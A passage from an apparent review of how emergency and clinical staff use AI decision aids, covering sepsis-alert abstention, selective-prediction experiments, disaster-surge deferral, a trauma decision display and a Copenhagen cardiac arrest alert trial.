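COMPOSER gave 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour in the emergency department of the hospital that had supplied no training data, compared with 0.172 for a simpler neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label for this 78% reduction, but the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other refinements, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the label. The share of alarms that proved correct was also almost the same for both models (13.4% and 13.0%). With so many fewer false alarms, that share should have risen sharply unless correct alarms fell just as steeply, and COMPOSER's reported sensitivity of about 70% rules that out. The paper probably uses more than one way of counting alarms.

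At the first hospital, COMPOSER had far fewer false alarms than a commercial model in intensive care (0.029 per patient-hour against 0.132), but about as many in the emergency department (0.047 against 0.050). Its advantage in the emergency department was an earlier warning, typically 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial model.

### The before-and-after study

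Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER on 7 December 2022. When a patient's sepsis risk score passed a threshold, an alert with the main reasons appeared when the nurse opened the patient's chart, and the nurse could contact a physician from the same window. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 patients who had sepsis in the first five months of use with 5,065 from the nearly two years before.

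In the first five months with COMPOSER, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for season, patient mix, COVID-19 and other factors had forecast 11.4% without it, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen. This is plausible because the five months were mostly winter, when sepsis patients do worse. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

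Nurses received about 235 alerts a month and said they would notify a physician immediately in over half of cases. Patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner, which is a plausible way for the system to save lives. But this benefit comes from the alerts, so it is weak evidence about abstention.

The design can't isolate the effect of abstention because the alert, staff training, messaging tool and indeterminate label were introduced together, and no department used the model without the label. There was also no comparison group from the same months, so greater attention to sepsis could explain some of the improvement. The study included only patients who had sepsis, but abstention is meant to reduce false alarms, which concern patients who don't have it. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the alert's effect on those patients.

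The main text does not report how many patients were indeterminate or what happened to them. The alert fired only for scores above the threshold, so nurses apparently saw no alert for either indeterminate or low-risk patients. The San Diego system therefore withheld its answer without really handing the case over. Shashikumar and colleagues had already admitted that it was "not readily obvious" how staff should treat the two groups differently. They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data, for example, would prompt staff to order more tests.

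Researchers could measure what abstention adds by giving two randomly chosen groups of nurses the same model and alert, but switching off the indeterminate label for one group so that every patient gets a score. They would need to follow all patients, whether or not they had sepsis. Such trials are unlikely to come soon. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on the San Diego study, notes that few clinical models reach a randomised trial of any kind.

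*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that sends a case to a language model when the risk score falls in a range where it is unreliable. The language model considers 19 possible conditions, including several that resemble sepsis. This may resolve some cases without taking up staff time. But the two models are likely to miss some of the same things, especially if both use the same incomplete record, so a person still needs to be the last resort.

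### How people decide after a system abstains

Experiments show that people decide differently when they know that an AI has passed them the case. Developers often don't account for this when they estimate the benefit of deferral, because they combine the AI's answers with decisions that people made earlier, without any AI.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of spotting whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. On the labelled data, people were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%. Their deferral rule sent a photograph to a person when the AI's score fell in a middle range, with the limits set to maximise accuracy without deferring more than a fixed share. It deferred about 1% of the photographs. The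 AI was right on 97.8% of those it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred.

The team then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people, with different messages. They balanced the set so that the AI was right on exactly half.

| Message with the photograph | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% correct |
| "AI model deferred", without the AI's prediction | 61.9% correct |
| AI's prediction alone, on photographs the AI got wrong | 41.9% correct, compared with 50.6% under the other messages |

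Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard case and looked more closely. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, because they followed it more when it was wrong. The AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs that participants found difficult, so they were least able to reject its predictions when those were wrong.

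The low accuracy matters as much as the differences. Participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs, whereas people are right on 96% of all photographs. Reweighting the participants' results to match the AI's real record on deferred photographs also gives about 60%, barely above the AI's 57.7%. The participants were less practised than the volunteers who labelled the original data, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an agency that estimates h from ordinary calls could be wrong by a factor of ten.

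*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a more worrying effect among 259 US clinicians. They were given written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition needs its own treatment. The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI system. Half saw all the system's predictions. For the other half, the system replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

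| Decisions on conditions the AI got wrong or withheld | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed it, a significant increase of 11 percentage points over working alone. Overall accuracy after abstention did not differ significantly from working alone, but undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

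Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The predictions still on screen could also have drawn attention away from the withheld ones. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, but it gives some reason to hope that training would help.

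The cases were online vignettes, and the unaided cases always came first. The abstention rule used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system could not use the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

These results affect the break-even calculation. Suppose call takers err on 25% of the deferred calls when they sort them without AI. The agency then expects 40 + 50 = 90 errors instead of 100. If knowing that the AI has abstained raises their error rate by seven points, the gap in overall accuracy in the clinicians' study, the total is 104, so deferral that looked beneficial in the simulation would increase errors in use.

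The mix of deferred cases can also affect people's judgement. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. When the set was balanced, people classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90% of the images were smooth, this fell to 62%. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted that so many could be the same and switched their answer when they shouldn't have. If a system defers mostly suspected cardiac arrests, call takers might start to doubt the tenth in a row. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind. This would be easy to do, but they did not test it.

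Abstention also changes how people respond when the system does give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. The AI withheld advice from about half of them on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had experienced abstention switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among the rest, acceptance was lower after abstention (68% versus 73%), though this difference could be due to chance.

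Experienced staff who ignore a system that comments on everything might therefore pay attention to one that comments less often. But the AI's advice was correct throughout the experiment, so accepting more of it could only help. The participants had also read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, and some probably assumed that each recommendation had passed a test for this. In an emergency system, that assumption is dangerous whenever the test lets bad advice through.

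A system can delay its recommendation instead of withholding it entirely. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a system that compares the AI's confidence with an estimate of the person's chance of being right. When the person seems more likely to be right, the system either hides the recommendation or shows it only after the person has made an independent judgement. Delaying the recommendation suits a triage nurse with a minute to spare, since it provides a second opinion without influencing the nurse's initial judgement.

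### Unfamiliar cases that nobody notices

Every detector misses some cases, because comparing an input with the training data cannot reveal a problem that leaves no trace in the input. For example, a gauge stuck at an ordinary level sends a reading that looks normal, and a flooded house with an intact roof looks the same from the air as a dry one.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites recent studies of models that answer medical questions, in which abstention was almost unrelated to accuracy and models rarely abstained where it mattered clinically. It concludes that deferral moves errors around rather than removing them. That is too sweeping as a general rule, because deferral removes errors when people are more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases. But it is a fair warning about systems whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

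As with written warnings, users may assume that a case without a flag is safe. An agency can check for missed cases by sending a small random sample of answered cases to staff, without showing them the AI's answer. If the system answers 800 calls a day and staff re-sort 40 of them, the agency gets a running estimate of selective risk. The sample also keeps staff in practice on ordinary calls and gives them a more balanced mix of cases.

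### When a disaster makes every case unusual

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar calls and 5% of familiar ones. On an ordinary day with 1,000 calls, 20 are unfamiliar. The detector flags 16 of these and misses four. It also flags 49 familiar calls, bringing the total to 65. If staff spend four minutes on each flagged call, they need a little over four hours to handle them all.

The day after an earthquake, the centre receives 3,000 calls, and 60% are unlike anything in the training data. The detector now flags 1,440 unfamiliar calls and 60 familiar ones, which would take 100 hours to sort by hand. It also misses 360 unfamiliar calls, which the AI sorts as usual. The detector is as accurate as before, but the system now passes half the calls back to staff when they have the least time to handle them. Tired and hurried staff will also make more errors, and a call that waits an hour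 for a careful decision may turn out worse than one that gets a hasty decision.

A cap on deferrals, like the one Bondi and colleagues used, protects staff from overload, but it also means the system answers some cases it has flagged for a person. With a cap of 10%, the system would defer 300 calls after the earthquake and answer the other 1,200 it had flagged. Buyers of a capped system should ask what the software does with flagged calls above the cap, and whether the screen marks those answers as unreliable.

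A better response is to treat the surge as a signal. Shashikumar and colleagues propose using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases to trigger a review of the model. The San Diego hospitals track the median of every input on a dashboard and check the model's performance every two weeks. These checks suit slow changes, such as a new laboratory machine, but an emergency line needs a warning within minutes. In the example, the detector normally flags 6.5% of calls. If calls are independent, the chance that it flags 20 or more of any given 100 calls is well below one in 10,000. After the earthquake, it would flag half of all calls, so the count would reach 20 of the last 100 after about 30 calls. The software could then alert the supervisor that the AI no longer fits the situation. SAPEA advises looking for alternatives to AI in unprecedented crises, and this alarm would give supervisors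 a practical way to identify them.

### Fallback procedures

The supervisor then needs a way to work without the system. For emergency calls, this could be the printed question cards that the centre used before it bought the AI, with enough trained people to use them. An agency that cut its staff because the AI handles 80% of calls has no fallback, even if its manual describes one. It should work out in advance how many calls the remaining staff can sort in an hour, and arrange for a neighbouring centre to take the rest.

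The procedure also needs a default for cases that nobody has reviewed yet. After two minutes, the software could move a deferred call to the urgent queue until someone listens to it. This will send some ambulances needlessly, and after an earthquake there may be none to spare, so a supervisor must be able to change the default. Leaving the call unsorted at the bottom of the list is the worst choice because it treats "unknown" as "not urgent", much as the clinicians seem to have done.

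The handover message should be designed as carefully as the detector. The Serengeti experiment's results support telling people that the AI has deferred and hiding its guess. The clinicians' errors suggest that the message should also prompt the person to check for the dangerous possibility: "The AI has not assessed this call. Ask whether the patient is breathing normally." If the software can identify why it deferred, such as a bad line or an unsupported language, it should show that too. This wording is untested, and an agency could try it on past calls before relying on it.

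Staff should practise the switch by sorting calls for an hour each month with the AI turned off. The drill would reveal missing cards, forgotten passwords and staff who have never worked without the system. If it included the kinds of call the AI defers, it would also measure the human error rate, which the whole calculation depends on.

Staff also need a rule for switching the system back on. A fall in the number of flags is not sufficient, because the detector may be missing unfamiliar calls. Before the AI resumes, staff could compare its answers with their own on the last 100 calls they sorted by hand, and keep it off if it missed any urgent ones.

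## Results from trauma care, emergency calls and other time-critical work

Few experiments on confidence scores, explanations and abstention put people under time pressure, and fewer still recruited emergency staff. A small number of studies come closer to real emergencies. One tested trauma doctors against a countdown clock, another randomised live calls to an ambulance service, and others had people supervise robot vehicles in simulated missions. Some of these studies compared AI advice with no advice, so they can show whether a system helped, but not whether any particular transparency feature did, such as an uncertainty indicator, an explanation or a stated limit.

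### Trauma doctors and DecAide

When a badly injured child reaches hospital, the leader of the trauma team may have only minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display to help with these two decisions and tested it with 35 surgeons, physicians and other staff with trauma training. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* calls the prototype DecAide.

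The team first asked 19 physicians what such a display should contain. Seventeen wanted a recommendation, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive the treatment, and 15 wanted the patient data that the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, whereas US weather forecasters considered past performance essential. The physicians may have been thinking of the time spent treating a patient, when nobody can stop to read a validation report. But in the later experiment, some participants ignored the recommendations because they did not know how the system had been trained. Staff probably need information about the model's training and performance before a shift rather than during a case.

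In the experiment, each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, which took 91 seconds on average, while a monitor showed the vital signs. In every case, participants had to decide whether the patient needed blood and whether the patient needed brain surgery, no later than 30 seconds after the recording ended. Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. The need for blood was borderline in six, and the need for brain surgery was borderline in the other six.

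In three of the cases, participants had only the voice and the monitor. In three others, DecAide also gathered the reported findings on the screen as they came in and highlighted abnormal values and changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, it also gave a predicted risk and a recommendation for each treatment when the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of each participant's 12 recommendations were right and three wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

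One participant had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people. The table's overall figures come from Drexel University, and the rest come from Mastrianni and colleagues.

| Display | All decisions correct | Final answers chosen before the voice ended | Final answers chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55.8% | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Synthesis of findings | 56.3% | 55% correct | 65% correct |
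| Synthesis, then risk and recommendation | 64.4% | 64% correct | 68% correct |

After adjustment for decision difficulty and other factors, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). The synthesis alone had no significant effect. The difference between recommendations and the synthesis alone was also not significant (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the study does not establish that the recommendations added anything. Participants took about the same time with each display.

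The recommendations may have helped less than the headline result suggests, because participants often moved on before seeing them. About half of the first answers came before the voice had reported any examination findings. In the six cases with recommendations, participants made 408 decisions, and in 134 of them they answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 274, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 16 times. That is 4% of the 408 decisions, less than half of the gap between 64.4% and 55.8%, and some participants changed right answers to wrong ones. Recommendations could also have influenced the few participants who gave their first answer after seeing one.

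The middle column of the table supports the same conclusion. The second and third displays were identical until the voice ended, yet the answers people chose before then were right 64% of the time with one and 55% with the other. No recommendation had appeared yet, so it can't have changed anyone's mind. A small part of the gap arises because the 16 corrected answers dropped out of the group, and including them would lower the 64% to about 62%. The rest could be chance, or participants may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation to compare with their own answer.

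Wrong advice did little visible harm. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and answered correctly in 36 of them. Of the 34 wrong answers, participants had chosen 26 before they saw the recommendation, and only two people switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Underreliance, or rejecting advice that is right, was a larger problem. When participants had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in only 15 of 66 decisions. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

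This experiment did not test any transparency feature on its own. The synthesis partly explains the recommendation by showing the data behind it, but no group received recommendations without the synthesis. The predicted risk is a kind of uncertainty indicator, but it always appeared with the recommendation. The interviews before the experiment suggest that a risk level alone would not be enough. One physician responded to a "medium risk" label by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A display that states the risk, the threshold and the advice together would answer that question.

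Mastrianni and colleagues also suggest a more useful kind of uncertainty indicator. Trauma teams often have to choose between acting now and waiting for a scan. The system could estimate how likely the scan is to change its recommendation, how long the scan will take and how far the patient might deteriorate in the meantime. A team can act on "the scan takes 15 minutes and has a 5% chance of changing this advice" more easily than on "confidence 70%". Participants considered the synthesis fairly objective and had few worries about it, but a list of findings can hide that nobody has checked the abdomen, so the display could also list findings that nobody has collected yet.

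The participants worked alone at a computer, whereas trauma leaders decide with a team around them. Eighteen participants considered the system's recommendations and 12 ignored them, and some worried about the legal consequences of overruling it. In a real team, a surgeon who ignores the recommendations and an emergency physician who trusts them would have to resolve their disagreement while treating the patient.

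### Cardiac arrest alerts for dispatchers

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher can tell a bystander how to start chest compressions, but only after recognising the arrest. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an AI system for recognising arrests on live calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019.

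The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, the system randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other the software recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once.

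| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was significant. This disappointing result needs an explanation, because the model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers over all the calls it processed (85.0% against 77.5%).

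One reason the alerts made no clear difference is that the trial left little room for improvement. It included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were evidently easier for people to recognise too, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without seeing an alert. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5. A rough 95% interval for the true effect, based on the published counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

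Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82% of them were false. The model correctly cleared 97.4% of the calls that were not arrests, but arrests made up only 0.7% of all calls, so false alerts still outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. Dispatchers who learn this from experience will treat the next alert as probably wrong. In 22 of the 318 arrests, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the alert was on the screen.

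If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over the 16 months, and recognition would have come about 20 seconds sooner. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Ignoring the seconds saved, obeying every alert is worthwhile by the cost-loss rule if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending one needless response. Many people would say it is far worse than that. The extra journeys would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which a service might accept on a quiet night but not during a heatwave. Somebody has to make this choice for the whole service, but the trial in effect left it to each dispatcher on each call.

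The alert showed dispatchers only that a cardiac arrest was suspected. It left out the probability the software had calculated, so a call that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one with a very high probability. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* confirms that the tool also gave no explanation for its predictions. The trial measured the effect of this alert alone and provides no evidence about uncertainty indicators or explanations.

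A trial of the same design could easily include uncertainty indicators and explanations. One group of dispatchers could see only the alert, and another could see a graded alert with the words that triggered it, such as "he's making a snoring noise". In a second or two, a dispatcher could check those words against what the caller said. This might lead dispatchers to accept more true alerts, but the experiments on explanations suggest it could also lead them to accept more false ones, so the trial would have to count both.

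Two other features of the trial complicate the result. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from visible alerts to recognise arrests in calls where the alert was hidden. The servers were also too small for the workload, and the model was offline for a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers did not know when this happened. This was acceptable because the trial needed to keep them unaware of each call's group, but in everyday use they should always be able to tell whether a blank screen means the system has found nothing or is offline.

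Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they also call for a model with fewer false alarms. More training might help, but it would be hard to train people to obey alerts that are usually false. Much of the enthusiasm for such systems still comes from studies of recordings. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, for example, cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen as evidence of their potential. Such an analysis measures only how well a model classifies calls. The Copenhagen model performed just as well live as it had on recordings, but dispatchers did not do significantly better with its alerts.

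### Supervising unmanned vehicles

The experiments that best isolate the effect of explanations under working conditions come from military research. In a typical task, one person directs several unmanned vehicles, such as drones and boats, with help from a software agent that proposes plans. The work resembles assigning ambulances across a city, since several things happen at once and the software's suggestion may not reflect something the person knows.

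Many of these experiments follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency scheme. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next, and the display adds a layer of information for each. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* used a simulated defence of a military base. Its simplest display showed a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes, and the next added the agent's explanation of its reasoning. The agent was the same in both conditions, so a difference between them can be attributed to the explanation. The DecAide and Copenhagen studies could not isolate the effect of explanation in this way.

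*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* describes an experiment in which an agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right only 62.5% of the time. This gave participants many errors to catch. Each participant used all three levels of transparency, so differences between participants do not distort the comparison between levels.

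The results are fairly encouraging. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports on two studies in which more transparent agents improved operators' performance and helped them judge when to trust the agent. Operators' ratings of their own workload suggest that transparency need not make the work more demanding. These results are better than the average for explanations in the pooled experiments, possibly because of the kind of information provided. An operator who sees an agent's reasoning about fuel, speed and distance can tell which considerations the plan takes into account, and so which of the operator's own it leaves out.

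The findings on uncertainty are more mixed. In the two studies just described, trust rose with transparency up to a point, but showing uncertainty did not raise it further. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* also reports benefits from transparency, but warns that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and the perceived usability of the agent. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts.

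If that last result holds more widely, an agency that chooses a display by asking staff which one they like could reject the one that helps them most. Lower trust can also be appropriate. Operators should trust an agent somewhat less if it is wrong three times in eight, provided their trust falls on the missions where it is wrong. The effect of showing uncertainty is also harder to isolate than the effect of showing reasoning, because the designs tend to add uncertainty last, to an already fuller screen, so an operator who dislikes the final version may be objecting to the clutter.

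These publications belong to one line of research and may describe some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The missions were also simulated. The results are reasonable evidence about control rooms where a supervisor compares plans on a large screen, but poor evidence about dispatchers handling a panicking caller.

### Whether the advice should come first

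When people are under time pressure, it matters a good deal whether they see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three relevant experiments, none of them with emergency professionals.

Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. People disagreed with incorrect predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds, according to Domfeh and Dancy (2025) in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, instead had people make an initial decision about a spatial puzzle or a count before seeing the AI's recommendation. In that study, more time made people more likely to give up their own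 answer and accept the AI's.

These two apparently contradictory results are consistent if people stick to the first answer they encounter and need time to move away from it. Time pressure would then make people more likely to keep the AI's mistakes when they see its answer first, and their own mistakes when they answer first. The DecAide participants who kept a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation fit this pattern. The better order would therefore depend on whether the AI's or the person's first answer is more reliable for that kind of case, which an agency can measure from past cases.

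Swaroop and colleagues had people choose medications with AI advice that came before their initial decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two that sometimes left the advice out. Under time pressure, people responded faster when the advice came first, and their accuracy was similar. Services where seconds matter may therefore prefer to show advice immediately, provided the AI is reliable enough that its errors do less harm than the delay.

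Prompts that make people think before they see an AI's advice, such as by asking for a provisional answer or delaying the recommendation, have a mixed record even without time pressure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these prompts can reduce overreliance. But according to Mastrianni and colleagues, this and similar studies show that the prompts can lower acceptance of AI advice whether it is right or wrong, and that users in clinical and other settings consider systems with such prompts less useful. If the AI is fairly accurate, the prompts make sense only when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

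None of these experiments isolates the effect of an uncertainty indicator or an explanation, since they varied the timing of the advice rather than its content. Rastogi and colleagues came closest with a policy that gives people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Because confidence sets the time allowed, the policy could work even for users who would misread a percentage. It reduced people's tendency to stick to the AI's answer and improved joint accuracy, but it was combined with explanations, so it is hard to say how much the timing contributed.

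To see when the policy helps, suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 cases, 15 of them in the 30 cases where its confidence is low. Suppose also that people catch 48% of errors with 10 seconds per case and 67% with 25 seconds, as in Rastogi's experiment.

| Time per case | Total time | Errors caught if confidence is informative | Errors caught if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds for all | 1,000 seconds | 9.6 | 9.6 |
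| 25 seconds for the 30 doubtful cases, 10 for the rest | 1,450 seconds | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| 25 seconds for all | 2,500 seconds | 13.4 | 13.4 |

When the AI's confidence helps predict its errors, the policy achieves three-quarters of the possible gain for under a third of the extra time. If errors are spread evenly over confident and doubtful cases, 30% of the extra time yields only 30% of the gain. In a new region where the model is most confident about its worst mistakes, the policy would rush people through those cases. In medicine, an unclear call may also be urgent, so under a rule that allows 25 seconds for doubtful calls, dispatchers should send help first and use the time to decide whether to cancel it.

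### Displays for ambulance crews

Unlike dispatchers and vehicle supervisors, who work at desks, paramedics may have both hands on a patient while a radio, a siren and a relative compete for their attention. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States about the technology they use and what AI might add. The clinicians worried about privacy, legal liability, unreliable equipment, systems that miss the context of a scene, loss of professional autonomy, and extra steps in their work. Hou and colleagues see these concerns as connected, because crews need a shared understanding of what is happening to work well, and an AI system can disrupt it.

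Emergency AI could disrupt a crew's work in ways that a confidence score doesn't address. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people who monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. A paramedic who leaves the vital signs to an AI may therefore be slower to see a patient getting worse. Advice that arrives one step at a time can also hide where the case is heading, so the crew can't prepare for the next stage.

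Unfamiliar displays are a particular risk under stress. In a simulated cardiac emergency that Hou and colleagues describe, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, overall performance and later recall of the case got worse. Hou's interviewees spoke of "falling to the level of training". A colour code or probability that crews have seen only in a slide presentation will probably be among the first things they stop using, and they are more likely to keep using one that they have used in every drill.

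In interviews with 20 ambulance clinicians from four agencies in the northeastern United States, participants asked for automatic prompts about possible conditions and treatments, alerts for critical safety events, and hands-free ways to look up a protocol, such as voice commands. They also wanted the frequency of alerts balanced against their urgency, because too many alerts would disrupt their work and lead people to ignore them.

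These wishes rule out several designs that would suit an office. The alternatives in the table are inferences from the interviews, and crews would need to try them in simulations.

| Feature in its usual form | Problem for an ambulance crew | Version more likely to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence percentage on a tablet | Nobody is looking at the tablet | Speak only when a result is too doubtful to use |
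| Explanation that opens with a tap | Both hands are busy | One reason included in the prompt: "possible stroke: face drooping on one side" |
| Sound for every warning | Crews tune it out, or the siren drowns it | Sound for immediate threats to life, silent text for the rest |
| List of limits in a manual | Nobody can read it at the scene | A check when the crew enters the patient's age: "not tested on infants" |

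Voice interfaces have weaknesses too. Speech recognition may fail beside a running engine, and a spoken prompt can play over a patient's speech or a radio message. The patient and relatives will also hear the prompt, which matters if it is "possible overdose".

Phone and radio often convey too little of the context of an emergency. *Bridging the prehospital communication gap* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another hands-free option, smart glasses that send a paramedic's view and patient data to a remote physician in real time. The glasses do not display AI advice, so the study does not test any transparency feature on its own. They could still be useful alongside an AI system that abstains, because a physician who can see the patient is much better able to take over a doubtful case than one who has only a radio description.

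Both sets of interviews recorded what crews say they want but did not measure their decisions. The vehicle experiments give some reason to expect that the display people like will differ from the one that helps them.

### How little disaster research measures decisions

The shortage of decision data is even greater for floods, earthquakes and other disasters. Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 studies of people working with AI in disaster management, looking for those with practical or empirical evidence and a bearing on decisions. Their descriptions suggest that only a handful of the studies measured people's decisions, though they give no count. The review therefore seems to contain little evidence on whether transparency features help.

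Most of the results they report are about the technology. One system classified disaster videos with up to 73% accuracy. Another sorted messages from damaged areas and a third proposed temporary housing, both with 85% accuracy. Several other studies present a framework or design but no measured outcome. These figures can be useful to a developer, but the Copenhagen trial shows that a model can outperform the people it advises and leave their decisions almost unchanged.

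The exceptions measured something closer to field performance. An augmented-reality system called Ajna, which helps search teams locate people and objects through walls, cut search-and-rescue task time by 15%. A drone command platform cut decision-making delays by 25% in simulations. Both results are for whole systems, so neither isolates the effect of a transparency feature. The review also includes work by Humer and colleagues on how heat maps and similar past cases affect decisions in safety-critical tasks. They found that such explanations can build confidence but can also mislead when the explanations don't match how people think about the problem.

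The most precise behavioural result in the review, a rise from 48% to 67% in Rastogi's experiment, comes from predicting student performance. Domfeh and Dancy acknowledge that nobody fully understands how well explanations work under stress and mental load, and they call for tests in live deployments.

Such tests are rare partly because they need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an uncertainty indicator raises the share of AI errors emergency managers catch from 50% to 65%, a team needs about 170 AI errors in each group, with and without the indicator, even if every decision is independent. The DecAide participants saw 71 wrong recommendations in total, and recruiting them took six hospital systems. A single flood exercise might produce ten errors. Agencies that already run yearly exercises could reach the necessary number together if they used the same scenarios, planted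 the same errors and showed the indicator to randomly chosen teams.
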